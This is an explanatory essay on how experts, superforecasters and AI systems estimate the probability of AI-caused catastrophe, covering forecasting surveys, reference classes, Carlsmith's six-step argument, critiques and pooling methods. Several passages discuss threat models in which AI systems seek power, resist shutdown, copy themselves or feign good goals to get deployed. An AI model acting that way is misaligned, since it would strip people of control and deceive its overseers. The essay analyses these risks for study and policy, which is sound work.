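Progress in mathematics doesn't show that AI will match the best humans at physical work by 2030, as the rapid scenario requires. But it makes the estimates for slow progress less relevant. Someone whose estimates matched the panel's medians would put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. If they became certain that progress would be rapid, they would raise that to 10% without changing their mind about how dangerous such AI is.

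### Forecasting rapid progress and deciding to cause it

The institute writes that "moving from the slow world to the rapid world" multiplies the risk by five. Panellists estimated the risk if progress turns out to be rapid, which can differ from the risk if someone causes it to be rapid. Their forecasts therefore don't show that speeding AI up would make a catastrophe five times as likely, or that slowing it down would remove four-fifths of the danger.

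Alexander illustrates the difference with an election. If an already weak economy helps Democrats win, a forecaster could correctly predict a weak economy in the year after a Democratic victory, even if voting for Democrats had no effect on the economy.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose companies have a 50% chance of ending up in a race. In a race, progress has an 80% chance of being rapid, and companies skip safety tests, so the chance of catastrophe is 10% at any speed. Without a race, progress has a 20% chance of being rapid and the chance of catastrophe is 2% at any speed. Then

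P(catastrophe | rapid) = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%

P(catastrophe | slow) = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

In this example, catastrophe is more than twice as likely when progress is rapid, but the speed does not cause it, so a government that slowed AI down without ending the race would not reduce the risk.

In their written explanations, both optimistic and pessimistic panellists said that faster progress is itself dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. So part of the fivefold difference probably reflects the harm they think speed would cause, but the survey can't show how much.

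Forecasters can get closer to a causal estimate by holding other circumstances fixed. They could estimate the risk under rapid and slow progress, first assuming a race and then assuming none. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to assess but feasible for an AI system. The institute is using the computer strategy game *Freeciv* to study how well AI systems can make causal forecasts. Unlike in the real world, researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

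### Whether the estimate includes a response

An estimate for a world of rapid progress can also take into account what people would do to prevent a catastrophe. Some panellists thought a catastrophe on this scale unlikely because smaller disasters would first lead governments to impose protective rules. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

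Someone who puts the risk at 10% if progress is rapid might therefore think it is 18% without such rules and 2% with them, with both cases equally likely. The 10% alone doesn't show how large the risk would be without the rules. The survey at Nate Soares's Harvard talk avoided this ambiguity by ruling out most outside intervention.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, studied the effect of a response more directly by asking 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, both under business as usual and with pragmatic measures to reduce harm. According to their summary, *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years under business as usual. With the measures, five risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, were still above 10%, and all 24 were above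 5%.

These figures are far higher than LEAP's 0.08% to 1% by 2030, but they cover much smaller catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues counted events causing more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable intangible harm to civilisation, while LEAP's threshold is about 800 million deaths. The fall from 18 risks to five also doesn't show how much the experts expected the measures to reduce each risk, because a drop from 11% to 9% would count the same as a drop from 40% to 6%.

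### Smaller disasters that people can check

Harford suggests that people might learn something about larger risks from smaller losses of life or money, which they can observe. In the May–June survey, the institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public said 35%. The disagreement between superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament may therefore have been about how bad AI disasters can get, not whether they will happen.

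Both groups thought that if such an event happens by 2050, there is a 50% chance it will happen by 2035. The experts' 62% estimate for 2050 therefore implies a 31% chance by 2035. If several such disasters occur before 2030, it will be clear that forecasters who considered them unlikely were mistaken.

It is less clear what a small disaster would imply about a large one. Going from 50 deaths to 800 million takes more than seven tenfold increases. If each increase made a disaster three times less likely, the experts' 62% for the smaller disaster would shrink to about 0.02%, roughly a hundredth of the 2% they gave for a global catastrophe by 2050. Most of them probably don't think of a global catastrophe as a very large version of an ordinary accident. They expected the smaller disasters to come mainly from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, neither of which would show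 that AI could take over the world. A small disaster might even lower the risk of a large one if it prompted governments to improve safeguards.

Epidemics provide a closer link, because the same methods could cause a small disaster or a large one. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median estimate among 46 experts in biology and biosecurity was a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. At constant rates, the chance of such an epidemic within ten years would be about 3% or 14%. Ten years without one would be only slight evidence for the lower estimate, but anyone could test much sooner whether AI had gained the abilities.

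Whatever event the forecasts concern, it is also impossible to test the forecasts for every scenario, because at most one scenario will happen. The median expert expected people to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and $70 billion if it is rapid. If progress is rapid, anyone can compare the $70 billion with the FBI's figure, but nobody will ever learn whether $46 billion was a good forecast for a slower world.

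### When AI systems make the forecast

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a public dashboard of forecasts by AI systems. According to AIRO, every week each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The institute uses the four models with the highest scores on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each family, and publishes the median of their forecasts. At the launch these models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

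| AI-caused global catastrophe by | AI models, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The institute also had each model forecast how capable the best AI would be six months later. When each model assumed a result at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose. The increase for the group was a factor of 1.42. That assumption is much milder than LEAP's rapid scenario, so the much smaller increase isn't surprising.

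There is good evidence that AI systems can forecast ordinary events. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that the best of them are now statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the institute's benchmark. But according to Alexander, the institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, the kind that matter here, and the experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Like people, AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Nobody can measure how accurately they forecast global catastrophes, for the same reasons that apply to people.

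An AI system's estimate may partly reflect what people have written. Language models learn from human text, which includes surveys and interviews about P(doom), and AIRO's models can look up more. Some of what they find will be wrong. For example, the institute's launch post wrongly presents Dario Amodei's 25% estimate for things going very badly as an estimate for human extinction.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how more than 200 models answered the basic extinction question from the AI Impacts surveys. Their median estimate was 10% and their mean was 10.2%. The middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for AI researchers. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones but did not give higher estimates.

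The models' agreement on 10% is less impressive because they learn from much of the same text. Their answers fall between the researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16.2%, as they would if the models were roughly summarizing published opinion. If that is what they are doing, averaging their estimates with the researchers' would count the researchers' opinions twice. AI companies, which have a stake in how dangerous AI seems, also train their models in how to discuss sensitive subjects.

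Researchers could test how much the models rely on published estimates by running the same model with and without access to them. They could also add invented surveys to the search results, with median estimates of 1% in some runs and 30% in others. If the model's answer followed the invented surveys, it would mostly reflect other people's apparent opinions. If the answer hardly changed, that would be better evidence of independent reasoning, although the model could still be repeating opinions from its training data.

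A weekly forecast may be more useful for tracking changes than for its exact level, but replacing one of the models can also change the forecast. At launch, the models' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Suppose the middle two estimates were 5.5% and 6.5%, which would give the published median of 6%. If a new model that estimated 8% replaced Opus 5, the median would rise to 7% even though the danger had not increased.

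## Reference classes, step-by-step arguments and organised debate

Survey respondents and forecasters can give a probability of AI catastrophe without saying how they reached it. People who do explain their numbers mostly use one of two methods. Some look for similar events in the past and ask how often those ended badly. Others divide the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the estimates. Two careful people using the same method can get answers thousands of times apart, because the answer depends heavily on which past cases they count or how likely they think each step is.

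### Starting from past cases

A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone takes a base rate. Choosing a different class can move the starting probability of AI catastrophe from nearly zero to more than half, whereas a car insurer who chooses a slightly different set of drivers gets a similar estimate of risk.

Suppose someone treats advanced AI as one more new technology. No invention has wiped out humanity, but a clean record doesn't prove that the risk is zero. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to handle such records. If an event has happened s times in n cases, the rule puts its probability in the next case at

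(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For 1,000 important inventions and no extinctions, Laplace's rule of succession gives about a 0.1% chance that the next invention causes one. If someone counts only inventions smarter than people, there are no past cases, and the same rule gives 50%.

| Reference class | Past cases | Rough starting point for extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Important inventions | None of 1,000 wiped out humanity | 0.1% per invention |
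| Large mammals that met a more intelligent species | Most kinds died out in the Americas and Australia, but most survived in Africa | Above or below 50%, depending on the continent |
| Predictions that the world will end | All wrong so far | Close to 0% |
| Industrial accidents | Common, but none has come close to killing everyone | About 1 in 800,000 per century |

The figure for accidents is only an illustration. It assumes that an accident kills 10,000 people about once a century, and that accidents ten times as deadly are ten times as rare. An accident that killed 8 billion people would be 800,000 times as deadly.

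None of these classes fits AI well. Mammoths did not design humans or train them to be helpful, as people do with AI systems. Chimpanzees, also in the mammal class, have survived but have no say in what humans do with the world, so they are a precedent for losing control but not for extinction. The record of failed doomsday predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one. Most accidents stop by themselves, but an AI system pursuing a goal might work around attempts to stop it.

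John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis, so he belongs to both classes, and the statistics don't settle whether he should go. Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, which for Smith would be English people with tuberculosis. For AI, the narrowest relevant class contains no past cases, and the wider classes give different probabilities.

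Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem affects accounts of probability as a degree of belief, as well as the frequency accounts to which many people think it is limited. The only exceptions, he argued, are accounts that demand so little of those beliefs that it becomes unclear why anyone should act on them. His partial solution was to treat every probability as conditional. Smith has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis. Both are correct, but Smith still has to decide which one to act on.

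A P(doom) of 15% given without reasons is almost impossible to refute. But if a person says 15% because they expect AI systems to start resisting shutdown, other people can check that expectation, and the person should lower the number if it turns out to be false. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against P(doom), therefore goes too far when it uses Hájek's argument to conclude that such a number contains no information about the world.

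Many forecasters mix several reference classes. Someone who gives 90% weight to the record of inventions (0.1%) and 10% weight to displaced species (say 60%) gets a probability of about 6%. Nearly all of that comes from the displaced species, so the result depends mostly on how much weight that class gets, which past cases can't determine.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith produced the best-known estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps. In April 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, he estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that can make and carry out plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking or persuasion.

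He gives each probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened. The table also shows the answers of three reviewers of his argument: the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad.

| Step | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 30% | 77% | 75% |
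| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 15% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| The problem grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 30% | 95% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 98% |
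| Product | 5% | 0.4% | 44% | 0.00002% |

Carlsmith's calculation was

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He gave only 40% to the third step because a system might behave well enough in the situations it encounters, even if nobody can make it safe in every possible one. He also gave 40% to the fifth, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, is still far from the end of human control, and he thought the world might respond in time.

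Carlsmith had little confidence in the 5%. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also noticed that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%, but did not say at the time which steps had changed.

AI companies now sell systems that plan and carry out long tasks, so the first two steps look much more likely than they did in 2021. If both were certain, Carlsmith's original numbers for the other steps would give about 10%. The reviewers disagreed mostly about the later steps. Kokotajlo and Thorstad gave nearly the same probability for the first step, but Kokotajlo's was 750 times Thorstad's for the third and 190 times for the fifth. A single P(doom) from each of them would not have shown which steps they disagreed about.

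Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if power would help an AI system achieve many different goals, it does not follow that the system would seek power. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Even a system that did seek some power might not seek enough to disempower everyone. Carlsmith's conclusion depends on the much stronger claim that systems would seek that much power, and Thorstad finds no good argument for it.

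Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would misunderstand their instructions in disastrous ways. A well-known example is an AI that gives everyone tumours because someone told it to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he suggested this plan to the language model GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Defenders of the argument often pass over the important distinction between finding power useful and seeking it whatever the consequences. The chatbot's answer is weaker evidence because, as Carlsmith points out, a system that wanted people to deploy it would have a reason to say the right thing regardless of its real goals. Finding the argument for a step unconvincing doesn't show that the step is false. It might justify a probability of 20% or 30%, but 0.1% requires a positive reason to expect that safe systems will be almost as easy to build as unsafe ones.

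### Whether long chains bias the answer

Kokotajlo's probabilities for the steps multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. One of his worries was what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look unlikely by dividing it into many steps.

Carlsmith himself listed three ways this could happen. People may hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the total. Ten steps that are each 99% likely have a combined probability of about 90%, but someone who never goes above 90% for any step would get about 35%. People may also fail to fully imagine what the earlier steps imply. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions, the precautions are probably poor, and the next step should look more likely than it does today. A catastrophe could also happen without passing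 through all six steps, which is why Carlsmith considered adding a percentage point or two to his total.

Nate Soares thought that survival, not catastrophe, should be treated as the outcome that requires a long list of things to go right. He used only three steps and estimated at least a 77% chance of catastrophe. The forecaster Eli Lifland made a similar complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thought Carlsmith should have asked how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it could avoid one particular disaster.

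An estimate can depend heavily on whether the argument lists steps to catastrophe or steps to survival. Someone who never gives any step more than 80% will put the risk of catastrophe at no more than about 26% if there are six steps to catastrophe, but at no less than about 74% if there are six steps to survival. The same person could give both answers without noticing that they contradict each other.

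Chains can also make the answer too high, because random errors tend to raise very small probabilities. With the 5% error rate from the earlier illustration, people would on average judge a 1% step to be 5.9% likely. Multiplying two such steps would give about 0.35%, when the right answer is 0.01%. Long chains therefore tend to give answers that are too low when most steps are nearly certain and too high when some are very unlikely. A short argument, however, may hide several doubtful assumptions inside one step.

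Carlsmith tried a three-step version of his argument and got 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5%. This is only slightly reassuring, because he already knew the six-step result. In a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, the average overall estimate was also roughly what their answers to the separate steps implied. But they saw the steps and the overall question together, so they could adjust one to fit the other. A better test would randomly assign people to estimate the overall probability directly, through steps leading to catastrophe, or through steps leading to survival.

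The final estimate can seem less reasonable when restated as the chance that no catastrophe happens. A reader of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that 5% amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident. Carlsmith himself worried that 5% might be too high, because the scenario felt to him like one very specific way the future could go, and most such visions turn out to be wrong.

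### Replacing each number with a distribution

The survey of 42 people comes from Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which tried to replace Carlsmith's single numbers with the whole range of people's answers. For each step, Bates picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the answers together. After 5,000 repetitions, about half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. Bates summarised the results with a geometric mean of the odds, which came to 1.6%. Multiplying the average answer for each step had given 18.7%.

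Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method to explain why nobody has found aliens. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The expected number would be 5 billion, but finding none would not be surprising, because there would be a 50% chance that none existed.

A smaller example shows what the method does to AI risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. There are four equally likely combinations:

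| First step | Second step | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

In three of the four cases the risk is below 10%, so "we probably live in a low-risk world" is correct. But someone who has to bet before learning which case is real should use the simple average, 25%. Assigning each step 50% and multiplying also produces 25%, so uncertainty about the steps has not reduced the risk. The geometric mean of the odds is lower, about 12.5%, only because it gives less weight to the dangerous case.

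Bates's 1.6% therefore comes largely from the choice of average, which readers challenged. In the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates said there were sound reasons to use the geometric mean by default but acknowledged a reasonable argument for simple means.

Picking answers at random also separates answers that came from the same person. Kokotajlo gave high answers to every step and Garfinkel gave mostly low ones, but Bates's method would combine some of Kokotajlo's answers with some of Garfinkel's. If the two steps in the example always had the same probability, the only possible products would be 1% and 81%, and the average would rise from 25% to 41%. Bates acknowledged that the method works badly when answers are correlated. The method also makes the large assumption that disagreement among 42 people shows how the risk varies between possible worlds.

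The essay's advice on research may be its most useful part. If the risk is probably either very low or very high, it is worth finding out which. Bates found that the best clue would be whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take over, a question that had received little study.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should ignore all such estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue roughly as follows:

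1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons that they could reasonably accept.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a good record of forecasting.
3. No past case is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI.
4. No theory can predict it.
5. No forecasting record shows skill at predicting it.
6. Estimates of the risk therefore cannot justify costly restrictions on AI.

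Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that no event has a single correct reference class. The forecaster Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no exact precedent, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. But Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI is much less like anything in the past, and that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution show almost nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

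They use asteroid impacts as an example of a risk with a reliable theory behind it. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often larger ones should happen. Physics and data from nuclear tests show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. No similar theory connects the computing power of an AI system to the chance that people lose control of it.

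Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that forecasting records can't reveal whether someone overestimates very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show with 95% confidence that this forecaster has the worse Brier score.

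But they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, luck would affect their scores in almost the same way, and around 80,000 forecasts would be enough. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, it would take only about 800. A simpler test can detect overestimation. If someone gives a 1% chance to 300 unrelated events and none happens, their estimates were probably too high, since 300 events that each had a 1% chance would all fail to happen only 5% of the time.

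So researchers could find out whether someone exaggerates rare risks, although few tournaments include enough suitable questions. The third premise is harder to reject, because skill at judging other rare events may not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the published estimates to be too high, partly because some scoring rules impose an enormous penalty on anyone who gives almost no chance to something that then happens, so uncertain forecasters will prefer the top of their range. This reason is weak, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% should report about 1%, which is the same average a bet would require.

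### Deciding without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, but they object to governments using the ones given for AI catastrophe. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) misses this point when it attributes their essay to a failure to grasp the basics of Bayesian reasoning.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, gives a better reply. Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and, before that, the Forecasting Research Institute, so she had an interest in defending forecasts. She notes that Narayanan and Kapoor also make forecasts, but in words rather than numbers. They write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, a claim with no better reference class than the estimates they reject.

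Hickman's main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, when a Foreign Policy headline said Moscow probably wouldn't attack, Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24. The forecasts were clearly more useful than the headline. But the invasion was only weeks away and there was plenty of evidence about it, so the example doesn't show that forecasts about AI in 2100 are useful.

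The most important reply is that a government cannot avoid the decision by declining to estimate the risk. It will either restrict AI or not, and either choice makes sense only for some range of probabilities. Suppose a policy would cost $10 billion and reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth, and the government values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million. The policy is worth the money if the risk is above

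$10 billion ÷ (0.1 × $8,000 trillion) = 0.0000125

or 1 in 80,000. The government doesn't need to know whether the risk is 1% or 10%, since either is far above the threshold. A minister who rejects the policy on grounds of cost is acting as though the risk is below 1 in 80,000, whether or not anyone says so.

*X-Risk Agnosticism* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Someone unsure which view of the world is right should give some weight to each. If they give 10% weight to a view that puts the risk at 20%, their overall estimate must be at least 2%, even if every other view puts the risk at zero.

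Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such calculations can justify almost any policy, which is also a weakness of Gowers's count of expected lives. When a calculation also counts trillions of people who might live in the future, the threshold falls so low that no evidence could bring the risk below it. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance that God exists justifies belief. The 10% weight in the example is also as hard to justify as a P(doom).

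They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. The Cosmos Institute adds that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one, by funding several approaches at once, preferring steps they can reverse and setting thresholds at which they will do more. This advice is sensible for measures with small drawbacks, but it doesn't help with a measure that has large drawbacks and is worthwhile only if the risk is high, such as a long pause in AI development. Someone has to judge how high the risk is before choosing such a measure, and the public can challenge that judgement more easily if it is stated.

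A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a separate problem, which is that AI risk has no baseline to measure from. For an asteroid, experts can estimate the risk if nobody acts, then subtract the amount a defence would reduce it. But AI companies make their systems more controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is unclear what "doing nothing about safety" would mean.

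### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

If people disagree because they have not understood each other, a long and well-organised discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tried such a discussion in April and May 2023, after few people had changed their minds in its 2022 tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the concerned experts.

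The participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's median was still about 170 times as high as the sceptics'. Much of the small change had nothing to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the medians don't represent experts or superforecasters in general.

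The definition of catastrophe was narrow, covering only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI ruled over billions of comfortable humans would not have counted.

The gap does not seem to come from misunderstanding, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about what would happen next. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

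### What would change their minds

The organisers asked both groups to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

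Such numbers are small partly because people already take likely news into account. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person at 25% who thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 25%:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

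The news could change this person's mind a lot, but they can't predict which way. If two people knew of a question whose answer would almost certainly make them agree, they would already disagree less.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about whether researchers were learning to align AI systems, while the sceptics cared more about deadly new technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's economic effects or from many kinds of progress in its abilities. This helps explain why the argument about risk can continue even when AI advances much faster than forecasters expected.

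The groups almost agreed when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included bad outcomes that humanity would survive, such as AI causing the population to halve or human well-being to fall below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The sceptics therefore saw a real risk from AI, but mostly of harm that would come after 2100 or stop short of extinction. Because the organisers changed the period and the outcomes together, it is impossible to tell which change mattered more. Several sceptics called even their low estimates for 2100 worryingly high, and one thought that a 1% risk and a 25% risk called for the same response.

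### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to broader views about the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. In effect, the groups had chosen different reference classes, and no short-term question could show which was right.

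The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for predicting the future. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on theory, because precedent supports the other side. Another accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them. If an argument fails to persuade people chosen for their accurate forecasts, that is a reason to doubt it.

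That is a fair warning, but the sceptics' estimate also depends on an argument. Expecting the slow change of the past to continue after machines surpass people at nearly everything requires a theory of why it would. The first point in the concerned group's summary was that survival "requires many things to go right". Like Soares's chain, this makes survival depend on a series of conditions, and it tends to produce high estimates of catastrophe for the same reason that Carlsmith's chain may produce low ones.

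Both groups said they would learn a lot from finding out whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. The researchers think the most likely reason is that group members expect peers they trust to change their minds only in response to important new evidence. Members may also want to agree with their friends. If so, a whole group might change its view after only a few members had examined the evidence.

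The institute also tested a way to find more informative questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100. They wrote 75 questions based on the interviews and asked eight forecasters with strong records how much each answer would change their estimates. Among questions that would have answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

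The most informative question was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and governments would fail to respond effectively. Learning the answer was worth only about 6% as much to these forecasters as knowing for certain whether AI would cause extinction. For the best question from the forecasting sites, the figure was 0.28%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only eight forecasters. The researchers plan to check in 2030 whether people change their estimates as much as they said they would.

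## Whether the figures can be averaged or compared

Newspapers and policy analysts often want one number for what experts think about AI risk. An average means little if the experts answered different questions. Even when they answered the same question, two reasonable averaging formulas can give results that differ by a factor of four.

### When an average makes sense

Estimates can be averaged or compared only if they refer to the same event, by the same deadline and under the same assumptions. Even differences that look minor can change the answers. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants how likely human extinction was by 2100 if advanced AI arrived by 2070, and Hadshar reports the answers for two definitions of its arrival. The experts' median was 6% when arrival meant that cheap AI could replace all human labour or had changed the world as profoundly, but 3% when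 it meant that the world economy had grown by more than 15% in one year. The superforecasters' median was 1% under both definitions, and rose to 3% when the deadline for extinction was moved to 2200.

Averaging also depends on people saying what they believe. Someone who knows that the organisers will average the answers can exaggerate to pull the result their way. In a group of five, a person who believes the probability is 20% but answers 100% raises the mean by 16 percentage points. Anonymity removes the temptation to impress an audience, but not the incentive to shift the average.

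The estimates should be at least partly independent, because averaging cancels only the errors that people don't share. If everyone's errors are equally large and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, then n people are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 1,321 researchers who answered AI Impacts' basic extinction question in 2023 would be worth about five. Nobody knows the real correlation.

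Finally, people shouldn't already have moved their answers towards each other's, though this can conflict with a survey's other aims. Saeri and colleagues questioned their 272 experts in three anonymous rounds, according to MIT Sloan. They used the Delphi method, in which participants normally see a summary of the group's answers between rounds and can revise their own. This helps people correct mistakes but makes the final answers less independent.

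### Four ways to combine estimates

Surveys of AI risk usually report the median, which is the middle answer, or the arithmetic mean:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The geometric mean of odds uses odds instead of probabilities. A probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), so 20% has odds of 0.25. The rule multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back:

o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), then p = o / (1 + o)

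Logarithmic pooling extends this to questions with more than two possible outcomes. For each outcome x, it multiplies people's probabilities after raising each to a power that serves as that person's weight:

P(x) = c × P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ

The weights add up to 1, and the constant c makes the pooled probabilities add up to 100%. For a yes-or-no question with equal weights, this gives the same result as taking the geometric mean of the odds.

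Suppose five people put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The mean is 17.2% and the median is 5%. Their odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5, so the geometric mean of odds is

(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.046

which is equivalent to a probability of 4.4%. Changing one person's answer shows what each rule is sensitive to.

| Rule | Original answers | Lowest answer becomes one in a billion | Highest answer becomes 99% |
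|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.2% | 17.2% | 25.0% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.4% | 0.3% | 9.6% |

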